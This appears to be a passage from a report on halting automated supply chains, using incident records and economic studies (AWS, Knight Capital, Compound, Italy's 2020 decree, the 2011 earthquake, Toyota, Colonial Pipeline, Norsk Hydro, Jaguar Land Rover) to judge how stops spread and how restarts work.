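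Public incident reports give clearer evidence of how much metastable failures matter than of how often they happen. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of these reports and found 22 such failures at 11 organisations, according to their abstract, though their table lists 21. Retries sustained more than half of them, and engineers' errors and hidden bugs triggered about 45%. Most outages with a known length lasted more than an hour, and the longest lasted over three days. In more than 55% of cases, engineers recovered by shedding load (slowing or discarding requests). At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business in the preceding decade were metastable failures. However, only serious incidents reach the public record, and Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement where a report was vague. *Formal Analysis of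 Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulators and imitation services to predict when a service could get stuck. Engineers planning a halt could use the same tools to estimate how long they can pause a service before its customers' retries overwhelm it.

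### Amazon's cloud, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, many of its services in Northern Virginia failed, and full recovery took about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the cause in detail.

The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. To reach it, a program looks up its network address in a directory called the DNS. One automatic program, the Planner, regularly writes new plans for the directory entries. Three others, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. They work independently so that a fault in one does not stop the updates, but that night two of them interfered with each other:

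1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The other Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database.

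The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair, so people had to do it. They restored the directory at 2.25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure began, but the outage continued for nearly twelve more hours.

| Starting time (Pacific) | What was wrong | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| 11.48 p.m. | Programs could not find the database | Restored the directory by hand |
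| 2.25 a.m. | The system that manages physical servers was overwhelmed | Limited new work and restarted parts of that system |
| 5.30 a.m. | Health checks took working equipment out of service | Switched off automatic failover at 9.36 a.m. |
| 6.21 a.m. | New virtual machines had to wait for network connections | Reduced the load until the backlog cleared at 10.36 a.m. |

The 2.25 a.m. problem closely resembles the retry example. AWS's management system holds a *lease* on each physical server, a temporary registration that it has to keep renewing. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before clearing the queues with restarts.

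The health checks made the outage worse. They tested new machines that had not yet received their network settings, removed equipment that seemed faulty, and returned it when it passed the next test. The constant switching overloaded the checking system, which then triggered a larger automatic removal. Engineers disabled that part of the self-repair for about four and a half hours to bring working equipment back. AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

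The outage interfered with stopping virtual machines as well as starting them. Machines that were already running continued, but a server without a lease could not process changes to their state, which AWS says include shutting down. A company trying to shut down its ordering agent's virtual machine that night might have been unable to do so in the normal way. Customers also could not open a support case until 2.40 a.m. Amazon reported that the outage affected its own shopping site too.

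An earlier AWS outage, in February 2017, began when an employee deliberately took servers out of service while investigating a slow billing system. The employee was authorized to do this and was following an established procedure, but entered one value in the command incorrectly and removed many more servers than the few intended (AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*).

According to its own list, AWS publishes these summaries only for major outages. They therefore leave out the routine faults that automatic repair fixes unnoticed, which makes them poor evidence on whether self-repair is worth having. They are more useful for planning a halt, as evidence that engineers sometimes have to switch self-repair off and can do so quickly when one company controls the whole system.

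### Knight Capital: a repair that spread the fault

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares uncontrollably for 45 minutes. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, described what happened in its order against the company, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

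Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted those shares without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

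When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a huge position building but could not tell where it came from, so technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, and orders now activated it there too.

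Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second. Stopping the router did not undo the trades. The company was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Returning to the previous version is a standard response to a bad software update, but it would have helped only if the new code had been at fault. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. One of the firm's trading groups had software that stopped certain strategies when they lost too much money, but the router had no equivalent. From about 8 a.m., Knight's systems also sent staff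 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30.

Disconnecting first and diagnosing afterwards suits a program that is safe when it sends nothing. It would be dangerous for a cold store's refrigeration, but it would suit the wholesaler's ordering agent if the hospital had another way to get food.

### Compound: a week's notice to stop paying

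At Compound, people quickly understood the fault, but nobody had the authority to stop it immediately. Compound is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. Its users lend and borrow cryptocurrency and earn tokens called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the programs.

According to Compound's documentation, a proposal waits two days for review, voting takes three days, and an approved change waits at least two more before it takes effect, so every change takes at least a week. The delay gives users notice, so they can withdraw if they dislike a change, and makes it harder for an attacker to slip in a harmful one.

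On 29 September 2021, an approved update to the Compound protocol introduced a bug that let some users claim far too many COMP tokens. Within hours, they had claimed as many as 168,000, worth around $50 million (The Block, *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*). Two days later, the total exceeded $90 million (Morris, 2021, *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*).

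For emergencies, Compound had a group called the Pause Guardian, which could suspend new deposits, borrowing, transfers and forced sales of collateral without waiting for a vote, but could not stop users from claiming rewards.

Within hours of the discovery, a community member therefore proposed suspending all rewards. Token holders approved the proposal by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but the member cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that collect these rewards automatically, according to a newsletter from Compound (2021). Lavi explained in a forum post that a voting committee at Index Coop, another cryptocurrency organisation, had opposed the proposal for that reason. The committee then voted unanimously for a narrower repair that spared the other services. That repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug.

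Compound's community could have stopped the overpayments slightly sooner with a complete halt, but that would have damaged services that had not caused the problem, so it chose to wait for a selective one. By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 of the tokens they had claimed by mistake and still held about 200,000. Compound could only encourage them to return the rest.

The Pause Guardian is nevertheless a good model for a supply chain. It can suspend an activity quickly, but only a vote can restart it. It also cannot prevent users from repaying loans or withdrawing their money during an emergency stop. Its weakness was that it could stop only a few things.

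### Goods that nobody can roll back

Software engineers can return a program to an earlier version, but that doesn't undo what the program has already done. Knight still had to keep its trades, and Compound had to ask for its tokens back. Similarly, the wholesaler can restore yesterday's ordering agent in minutes, but the kitchen can't get back the ingredients it has cooked, and someone still has to find room for the pallets.

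Retries could waste more in a physical chain than on a server, where a repeated request takes up a fraction of a second. If the wholesaler's software repeats an order because no confirmation has arrived, and the kitchen's software treats the repeat as new, the kitchen cooks everything twice. Giving each order a unique number prevents this, because the kitchen's software can ignore a number it has already received. The number also helps with a halt, because the wholesaler can use it to cancel an order and any delayed copies without affecting other orders.

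Physical chains can get stuck in overload too. Brooker (2021), reviewing the paper by Bronson and colleagues on his blog, thought it overstated its novelty because people in health care, control engineering and operations research already knew such problems well. Suppose the warehouse can unload 35 lorries a day and normally receives 30. After a breakdown, lorries wait so long that their chilled food spoils, and the wholesaler orders replacements. The warehouse now has to handle both the spoiled loads and the new ones, so the queue may keep growing after the breakdown is over. The queue would grow much more slowly than one in software, and it could not grow beyond what the kitchen can cook and the haulage company can carry. It would also be harder to clear, because restarting the warehouse's software would not move the lorries, whereas restarting a server can empty its queue.

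But the slowness of physical repair can help operators. Besides setting the software's targets to zero, they can padlock the power switch of any conveyor that is safe to leave off, so that no controller can restart it.

AWS's engineers could disable several automatic systems in one day because their company ran all of them. The chilled-food chain is more like Compound, where a stop affected services that other people ran. The chain's eight organisations could copy Compound's Pause Guardian by letting the warehouse contractor block any product as soon as someone reports a danger, but requiring the kitchen and the wholesaler to agree before anyone releases it. This arrangement would have to cover every route a meal can take to a customer, including any direct lorries from the kitchen to the hospital.

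## Economy-wide evidence: Italy's 2020 production halt and the 2011 Japanese earthquake

Compound's token holders turned down a complete halt because it would have broken services that relied on the payments. The Italian government faced the same problem with an entire economy in March 2020, when it decided to close every workplace the country could do without for a few weeks to slow the spread of Covid-19. *In drastic move, Italy shuts most factories to halt virus* (Barry, 2020) described Italy as the first Western developed nation to idle most of its industry. The closure is probably the closest thing on record to a test of deliberately stopping a national production network.

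### How the decree worked

On 22 March the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, the prime minister's office, issued a decree that suspended all industrial and commercial production. It then made exceptions for:

- about 80 sectors on an attached list, including farming, food production and utilities;
- any firm whose work kept those sectors or essential public services supplied;
- continuous plants, if an interruption would seriously damage the plant or risk an accident;
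- aerospace, defence and other strategic firms;
- work that people could do from home.

Suppliers and continuous plants had to notify the prefect, who represents the national government in each province, and suppliers also had to name the customers they were serving. The prefect could order a firm to stop, but the firm could lawfully operate until then. Strategic firms needed permission before they could operate. Suspended firms had until 25 March to wind down and ship goods in stock.

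The chilled-food chain would have kept running, because food was on the list. To stay open, a workshop that made steel shelves for the chain's warehouse would have had to notify the prefect and name the warehouse company as a customer.

Prefects did not normally confirm that a firm could continue. The Comune di Venezia, for example, published instructions for continuous plants under which the prefecture would reply only if it meant to suspend the plant. Production in Italy therefore went ahead unless an official stopped it, the reverse of the rule on Toyota's assembly line, where a stop goes ahead unless a team leader cancels it.

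### How much of the economy stopped

Istat (2020), the national statistics office, counted 2.1 million firms with 7.1 million workers in the suspended sectors, just under 48% of the firms it covers. Fewer firms actually stopped, because some continued under a waiver. *First estimates of the effects of COVID-19 on young workers in Italy* notes that official estimates of this kind do not count those firms as active.

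Istat later surveyed firms with at least three workers for *Situazione e prospettive delle imprese nell'emergenza sanitaria Covid-19* (2020). When most restrictions ended on 4 May, 45% of these firms were still closed, 38.3% because of the decree and 6.7% by choice. Another 22.5% had closed but reopened before then, including about 60,000 firms that had requested an exemption. The remaining 32.5% had never closed. Among firms with 250 or more workers, 64% never closed, compared with 31% of those with three to nine.

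Industrial output in April 2020 was more than 40% lower than a year earlier, although lost orders from abroad caused some of that fall. Output recovered much of the loss in May. The Italian case suggests that a government can stop a large share of a country's production within days and restart it within weeks, at least when most owners and workers cooperate.

Firms used the supplier exemption more than any other. Blitz Quotidiano's *Coronavirus, il prefetto potrà sospendere aziende non in regola* reported that, by the Interior Ministry's count, prefects had received 105,727 notifications and suspended 2,296 firms, about 2%, up to 8 April. Another 38,534 notifications were under review, and those firms could operate in the meantime. *Relazione periodica sullo stato delle province* (2022), a report on the prefectures' work by Luiss, a university in Rome, gives separate figures for each exemption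 for all of 2020.

| Reason for staying open | What the firm had to do | Notifications or permits | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies a permitted sector or essential service | Notify the prefect | 123,573 | 1,884 (1.5%) |
| Continuous plant | Notify the prefect | 5,345 | 196 (3.7%) |
| Aerospace, defence or other strategic work | Get permission first | 1,553 permits granted | – |

The suspensions in the table add up to fewer than the ministry had counted by April, probably because some prefectures did not supply complete figures.

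A decree of 10 April, which took effect on 14 April, also loosened the rules by letting strategic firms start work after only giving notice, including those still waiting for permission. Prefects could also order a firm to keep running if the public needed its products. Only two prefectures reported using this power, 237 times in total.

### Did the exempt firms need to stay open?

Some claims were plainly false. In Campania, prefects stopped shoemakers, restaurants and amusement arcades, among others, that had claimed to be continuous plants. In Veneto, prefects suspended 20 of the 28 firms that had claimed this exemption. Elsewhere, firms that made doors and windows, rented out machinery or dealt in art objects claimed to supply essential sectors, and prefects rejected their claims.

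But real dependency could account for most of the notifications. If half of all firms are in permitted sectors and a workshop has five business customers drawn at random, the chance that at least one is in a permitted sector is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. On a generous reading of the decree, almost any firm with several business customers could truthfully say that it supplied a permitted one.

Few firms took advantage of this. Up to 8 April, there was about one notification for every twenty firms in suspended sectors. Many of the firms that sent none sold only to households and could not make such a claim, but others had little reason to stay open. Antonio Olivari, whose family firm makes door handles, told Barry that production made no sense while hardware shops were closed. The car industry had already stopped voluntarily, and the state was paying part of the wages of workers at closed firms. Like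 the three firms that could sell only to one another, these owners were willing to stop once their customers had stopped.

Legal uncertainty is a third explanation. The list left out some work that seemed obviously necessary, such as lift maintenance, and the advisory firm Bgt Grant Thornton told clients in doubt to notify the prefect as a precaution. Some notifications may therefore have come from firms that were free to operate without notifying.

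The share of firms that prefects suspended does not show which of these explanations is right, because it depends on how many claims they examined. If every claim still under review on 8 April had been false, the share of false claims would have been at least 39%, not 2%. The share of suppliers suspended stayed below 2% over the whole year, which counts against widespread fraud. But Brescia's prefecture alone received 17,145 notifications, and prefects had little reason to work through the backlog once the restrictions ended. Prefects in the north-east suspended twice as large a share of suppliers as those in the north-west, but this may only mean that they checked more carefully.

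No published study appears to have compared the notifications with firms' sales records. Such a comparison should be possible, because Italy has required electronic invoices between most businesses since 2019. The ministry did ask the finance police to check, in databases and on site, whether firms really had the trading relationships they claimed.

A supplier can have a real link to a permitted firm without being essential to it. A hospital that buys chairs from a furniture maker can manage for two months without new ones. The decree required a supplier's work to be necessary for its customers to keep operating, but an official can check that an invoice exists far more easily than whether the customer could have waited. If only one in ten links to permitted firms were essential, the workshop's chance of qualifying would fall from 97% to 23%. Real links probably explain most of the notifications,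 but many of those links could probably have been broken for a few weeks without serious harm.

S&P Global (2020) reported that the owner of the Taranto steelworks had shut down one blast furnace and kept two running. Unions accepted that those two had to stay on, but wanted the company to stop the rolling and finishing lines, which could stop safely and whose customers had mostly closed. Prefects in Verona made a similar distinction within some food and healthcare businesses, suspending only the part that served no essential supply chain.

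Automation could make such a system of exemptions either looser or stricter. Software could prepare a notification for every firm overnight, far more than the prefects could review. It could also let prefects check each claim against the customer's stocks and outstanding orders, which no Italian official could see in 2020. Italian unions threatened a strike to keep steel mills closed, pressed the government to shorten the list, and in some provinces helped prefects decide where to inspect. An automated plant would have no workforce to do any of this. The decree also aimed to keep people apart, so it offers no evidence on whether owners would as readily stop machines that run unattended.

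### What the partial halt cost in infections

Sparing essential sectors limited the economic damage but left the halt incomplete. *Lockdown, Essential Sectors, and Covid-19* (Di Porto, Naticchioni and Scrutinio, 2022) estimated the effect on health. About half of private employees worked in essential sectors, but their number per square kilometre of built-up land varied widely between provinces. The study compared how infections and deaths changed after 22 March in provinces where this density was high and provinces where it was low.

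In back-of-the-envelope calculations, they attributed about 47,000 Covid-19 cases, a third of those recorded in the first wave, and 13,000 deaths to the looser rules for these sectors. Closing everything would have killed people too, because hospitals and food producers would have shut. But finance, professional services and commerce had a much stronger effect than the other sectors, and some of that work can be done from home. A more selective list might therefore have prevented infections without disrupting supplies much.

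### How far the damage from the 2011 earthquake spread

Italy's figures are of little use for measuring how one firm's closure affects another, because so many firms closed at once. A natural disaster provides better evidence, because it stops firms in one area while leaving their customers and suppliers elsewhere undamaged.

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied the earthquake that struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011, together with the tsunami and nuclear accident that followed. They defined the disaster area as 41 municipalities that government decrees had listed as severely damaged or placed under evacuation orders, and found 20,861 firms with headquarters there. Using a credit-reporting agency's records of firms' customers and suppliers before the disaster, they counted how many links separated each firm in the rest of Japan from the disaster area. They compared the sales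 growth of firms closer to the area over the next year with that of firms at least five links away.

| Links from a disaster-area firm | Fall in sales growth among customers (percentage points) | Fall in sales growth among suppliers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A loss of 3.8% of a year's sales equals about two weeks of sales. The loss shrank with distance from the firm that closed, but it was still measurable among customers four links away.

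Several checks support the result. Before the earthquake, the affected firms had been growing at least as fast as the others. Power cuts do not explain the losses, because the pattern was similar in western Japan, where the grid runs at 60 Hz rather than the east's 50 Hz and electricity supplies held up. When Carvalho and colleagues replaced the real trading links with random ones, the effect almost disappeared. The main weakness is that the data place each firm at its headquarters, so some customers counted as undamaged may have had factories in the disaster area. Among firms with a single site, direct customers and suppliers lost 2.3 points, which is probably the safer figure.

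The four prefectures that contain the disaster area produce only 4.6% of Japan's output. Using a model fitted to their data, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without trading links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the model gives a reduction of 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled the estimated loss.

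These losses are far smaller than in the simulated lockdown of Tokyo, which cut Japan's daily output by 86% after a month. The two are not directly comparable, because Tokyo is a much larger part of the economy than the area the earthquake hit, and a few very bad weeks don't show up in annual sales. National industrial production was down 13.4% in April 2011, but within a year it had returned to its earlier rate of growth. Real firms repaired their sites, used other suppliers and made up some lost work, and the simulation did not allow most of these responses.

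### Inputs that are hard to replace

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 American disasters between 1980 and 2013, including hurricanes, blizzards and earthquakes. They treated a supplier as affected if a disaster struck the county of its headquarters. They identified trading links from the disclosures of listed American companies, which must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. They left out supplier-customer pairs whose headquarters were within 300 miles of each other, so that the same disaster was unlikely to hit both.

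When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, even though the suppliers in the sample accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. For each dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. Suppliers' sales growth fell most in the first three quarters after the disaster, and customers' sales growth fell most in the third and fourth. Customers' growth did not rise above normal afterwards, which suggests that they had lost those sales for good.

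The effect depended mainly on whether the customer could buy the same input elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat used three signs that an input is hard to replace.

| Sign that the input is hard to replace | Fall in customers' sales growth if the sign is present (points) | Fall if it is absent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's industry makes specialised goods, not standard commodities | 5.0 | 0.2 |
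| The supplier spends heavily on research | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| The supplier has many recent patents | 3.9 | 2.0 |

None of the figures in the right-hand column differs reliably from zero. When the missing input was hard to replace, the customer's other suppliers also lost sales, because a factory that lacks one part buys less of its other inputs.

This provides the test that the Italian decree lacked. Before exempting a supplier from a halt of most of the economy, a government could ask whether a permitted firm could replace the supplier's product within the planned length of the halt. In the chilled-food chain, the kitchen could buy milk from another dairy, but it might need weeks to approve a new tray that fits its sealing machine. The tray maker would then deserve an exemption more than the dairy, even though the dairy produces food.

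In the simulations, closing substitutes together can multiply the damage. Barrot and Sauvagnat found no sign of this in the American data, where customers did not lose more when a disaster hit a larger share of the supplier's industry, even when it hit more than half. That is mildly reassuring, but an average over hundreds of customers could easily miss the effect, because it was severe for only a tiny fraction of the simulated pairs of firms.

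Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest in a VoxEU article that their results plausibly extend to strikes, which are deliberate stops. A planned halt could do less harm than a hurricane, because customers would have time to stockpile and no factories would need rebuilding. But it could do more harm if it closed every supplier of an input at once.

Both studies measure the average size and reach of the damage well, but in economies where people made most purchasing decisions. Automated purchasing might find another dairy within minutes, reducing losses that were already small, but it could do much less to replace a specialised part that only one factory makes. Automated chains may also hold smaller stocks, so a shortage would reach customers sooner. Data that end in 2013 cannot show which of these changes would matter more.

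### Finding another route

An early version of the study by Carvalho and colleagues found that Japanese firms with trading partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading relationships. Their sales growth still fell, so the new partners did not make up the whole loss within the year.

Shipping companies adapted faster when attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement made the Red Sea dangerous from late 2023. In the first two months of 2024, trade volume through the Suez Canal was about half that of a year earlier, while volume around the Cape of Good Hope was about three-quarters higher. The detour added ten days or more to many deliveries, but most goods still arrived.

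Companies also route trade around deliberate government barriers. The United States raised tariffs on many Chinese goods from 2018, and China's share of American imports fell from about 22% in 2017 to about 13% in 2024. American companies bought more from Vietnam and Mexico, but factories there bought more parts from China, so some Chinese production still reached American customers indirectly. A tariff is weaker than a ban because it only raises the price, but a ban that covered only direct imports would leave the same gap.

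These adjustments were faster where an alternative already existed. Ships could change course within weeks because the route around Africa was open, whereas manufacturers took years to move production because many had to build factories first. A halt would therefore be hardest to maintain for products that many firms already have the spare capacity to make.

Ready meals are such a product. If the wholesaler's ordering agent can choose its own suppliers and the kitchen's meal containing peanut is blocked, the agent may order a similar meal from another kitchen the same evening. The hospital would still get its food. But if the peanut came from a spice mix that both kitchens buy, the replacement would be just as dangerous, and its label would not mention peanut either.

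## Companies that stopped, by choice or by accident

The spice mix that both kitchens buy is a *chokepoint*, a part with no substitute, so losing it would stop every product that needs it. Car factories need thousands of parts and keep only a few days' or hours' supply of many of them. Some of the best-documented industrial stoppages began when a carmaker lost its supply of a single part.

### Two short stops at Toyota

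On Sunday 27 February 2022, Kojima Industries, which makes metal, plastic and electronic parts for Toyota, found a virus and threatening messages on a server and shut the server down. Kojima's decision was quick and probably sensible, but it led to an accidental stoppage at Toyota, which halted all 28 production lines at its 14 Japanese plants two days later. BloombergQuint's *Toyota Idles Japan Plants as Supplier Hit by Cyberattack* put the loss at about 5% of the month's output. The lines restarted on Wednesday morning, according to Toyota's *Resumption of Operations at Domestic Plants from March 2 (Wed.)* (2022).

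The second stop, which involved no attacker, began on 28 August 2023, when Toyota's production order system failed. By the evening of the next day the same number of lines and plants had stopped. According to the company's explanation, reported in Car Throttle's *Toyota’s Recent Factory Shutdowns Caused By “Insufficient Disk Space” On Servers*, staff were deleting and reorganising old data during maintenance the day before the failure when the disks ran out of space. The backup ran on the same system and failed in the same way. Staff moved the data to a larger server, and Toyota planned to restart 25 lines on the morning of 30 August and the rest from the second shift.

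Both stoppages support the view that tight coupling makes a chain easy to stop, though nobody tried to keep the factories closed. An operator who wanted to stop making one unsafe model this way would have had to stop making all of them.

### The valve that 62 firms learned to make

Early on Saturday 1 February 1997, a fire at a factory owned by Aisin Seiki, one of Toyota's closest suppliers, destroyed the production lines for a brake part called a proportioning valve. The valve was about the size of a cigarette packet and cost 770 to 1,400 yen. Nearly every Toyota contained one, and Toyota bought them only from Aisin. Aisin made 32,500 a day for Toyota and other carmakers. Toyota had two or three days' stock, and replacing the special machinery could have taken months.

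Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997) interviewed managers at six of the companies involved and reconstructed the recovery in *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*.

| Date | Valves | Toyota group's assembly plants |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 1 Feb | Aisin sets up an emergency unit while the lines are still burning | |
| Sun 2 Feb | Aisin begins faxing drawings to other firms | |
| Mon 3 Feb | A supplier with 320 employees finishes the first trial valve | 20 of 30 lines stop |
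| Tue 4 Feb | The same supplier starts volume production | Nearly all close |
| Wed 5 Feb | Denso, a far larger supplier, starts volume production | Nearly all stay closed |
| Thu 6 Feb | Taiho Kogyo, another supplier, starts volume production | The first two reopen |
| Fri 7 Feb | Kayaba, a maker of shock absorbers, starts at 520 valves a day | The rest reopen on a single shift |
| Mon 10 Feb | | Output reaches 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, against 15,500 planned |

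Sixty-two firms agreed to make valves, and about 150 others helped, many by finding machines, drills and gauges. Most of the 62 had never made the part, and one normally made sewing machines. They used general-purpose machines, which were slow. Denso assigned about forty of these machines and reached 2,200 valves a day, only 7% of what Aisin's customers needed. A six-person workshop made its own drills. The firms started work before anyone had agreed who would pay them, and Toyota gave few direct orders. But they were losing money every day the car plants stayed shut, and a firm that refused to help risked its future business with Toyota.

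Critch doesn't say in his stories how fast other firms would replace one that closed. After the Aisin fire, replacement valves were in volume production in three days, and Toyota was close to normal output in nine. A regulator who tried to end production of the valve by closing its only factory would have failed within a week.

The comparison is imperfect because Aisin helped as much as it could. It supplied drawings, raw metal and the drills that had survived the fire, then assembled and inspected the finished valves. A government that closed a factory on purpose could forbid it to help. Workers might also object, as Nishiguchi and Beaudet point out that trade unions would generally not accept other firms taking over the work during a strike. An automated chain would have no unions, and its machines might need little more than the drawings to make the missing parts.

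Isuzu and Suzuki kept running through the crisis. They held three to five days' stock and could switch to models that did not use the valve, according to *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*, the published version of the study. Mitsubishi had about two days' stock and closed some lines. Three more days' supply for every customer would have been 97,500 valves, worth roughly 100 million yen, while Nishiguchi and Beaudet put the unavoidable losses at 20 to 30 billion yen. But a car has more than 30,000 parts and nobody knew which one would run out, so Toyota's thin stock was less foolish than these figures suggest. None of the companies Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed was considering larger stocks as a general policy.

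### Colonial Pipeline: fifteen minutes to stop, five days to restart

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the US Gulf Coast as far as New York, and supplies about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of its office systems. The control-room supervisor ordered a shutdown to keep the malware from reaching the computers that run the pipeline. Staff began shutting down at about 5.55 and by 6.10 had confirmed that all 5,500 miles were stopped. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the chief executive told Congress that any employee may stop work if they think safety is at risk. The crews on the platforms near Piper Alpha did not feel entitled to stop, although they could have.

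The stopped pipeline still needed attention. Staff kept it under pressure so that it could restart sooner, and they read the gauges in person because they could not see its condition on their screens. They also drove more than 29,000 miles along the route in case someone had attacked the pipe itself. A fully automated company with few field staff would have to rely on its sensors when it had most reason to doubt them.

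Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls, but Blount thought that even a 1% chance that they had would have justified the halt, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the transcript of a hearing held a month after the attack. The halt lasted about five and a half days. At a 1% chance, it was justified only if carrying on could have done as much damage as 550 days without the pipeline. An attack that burst the pipe in several places might have done nearly that much damage, but one that only stopped the pumps would not have. Stopping first was still reasonable, because the supervisor could not have known at 5 a.m. how long the restart would take, and nobody yet knew how far the attackers had got.

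Customers panicked, and some filled rubbish bags with petrol. Nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out. Federal agencies relaxed their limits on lorry drivers' hours and loads so more fuel could travel by road.

The restart depended on the office computers. Colonial had to check its systems for malware and restore those it needed to run the pipeline safely. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin for a decryption key that worked imperfectly, and the Department of Justice later recovered most of the bitcoin. The company began reopening its lines on the evening of 12 May, but a month after the attack it was still restoring seven finance systems.

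Colonial ran small sections of the pipeline by hand during the halt. Its staff considered running the whole system that way but decided that repairing the computers would be quicker. Blount told the senators that many of the people who had operated such pipelines manually were retiring or had already gone.

### Norsk Hydro: who still knew how

On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through the network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. The company isolated its plants from one another and told staff to leave their computers off.

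The smelters kept running, with staff doing more of the work by hand. They could hardly stop, because the pots would have solidified, as many did at Portland. The plants that press aluminium into shapes for window frames and car parts had more trouble, because each press makes many products for many customers and the order details were on computers that nobody could use. Some of these plants stopped. Others ran their machines manually from printed order lists, sometimes with help from retired workers. A week after the attack, this part of the business was producing at 70% to 80% of its normal rate, except for the unit that makes building systems, which was almost at a standstill.

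Manual fallback worked best where the job was the same every day. A smelter's crew can work without knowing who will buy the metal, but a press operator has to know which shape to make next. In the chilled-food chain, people could probably keep the refrigeration going by hand for weeks, but picking the right meals for each customer would be much harder unless someone printed the orders every evening.

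Hydro could also draw on workers who remembered how the plants ran before computers controlled so much of them. Hydro will lose that knowledge when those workers are gone, and a warehouse designed for robots from the start never had such workers. It may also lack aisles wide enough for people to walk down. Its owners would have to build in manual controls and pay people to practise using them.

### Jaguar Land Rover: five weeks without making cars

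The longest of the chosen halts was at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which shut down its own systems as a precaution after a cyberattack. Production stopped on 1 September 2025. CIR Magazine's *Cyber attack halts production at Jaguar Land Rover* reported that the halt closed three British sites and affected operations in Slovakia, Brazil and India. JLR extended the pause more than once and resumed production in October.

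JLR first restored the functions that could not wait that long, because garages needed spare parts, customers needed to register cars they had bought, and suppliers needed to be paid. By 25 September it had expanded its capacity to process invoices, begun returning its parts warehouse to full operation and restored the system for selling vehicles to dealers, according to JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). Staff paid suppliers manually until the automated payment system returned in October.

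Manufacturing restarted in stages, like a grid during a black start, and roughly in the order in which a car is built. JLR (2025) announced that workers would return on 8 October to the engine and battery plants, the presses that stamp body panels, the body and paint shops, and the centre that sends parts to its factories. Vehicle assembly in Slovakia and at Solihull would follow later that week, and the Halewood plant after that. JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) dates the return to normal output to mid-November, about eleven weeks after the halt began. JLR (2026) explained with its results for the quarter that even then it needed more time to distribute the vehicles worldwide.

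The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit organisation that assesses cyberattacks, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK about £1.9 billion and found that it harmed more than 5,000 organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The centre's range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. These figures include the effects of JLR's decision to halt. Nobody outside the company can tell how much production the attackers would have stopped if JLR had left its systems on, so the halt could have accounted for as much as most of the cost, or it could have saved money. JLR (2025) reported a loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items for the quarter to September, but it also blamed American tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models, so its accounts do not show what the halt cost either.

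A halt of this length can hurt suppliers most after it has ended. JLR normally pays suppliers 60 days after they send an invoice. A supplier that sent its last invoice on 31 August and its next on 8 October would have expected payments until the end of October, then none until early December. It would have had no income from JLR in November, when it was buying materials to work at full speed again. To close this gap, JLR offered to pay suppliers most of the price soon after it placed an order, up to 120 days earlier than usual. It began with the suppliers whose parts it needed for the restart.

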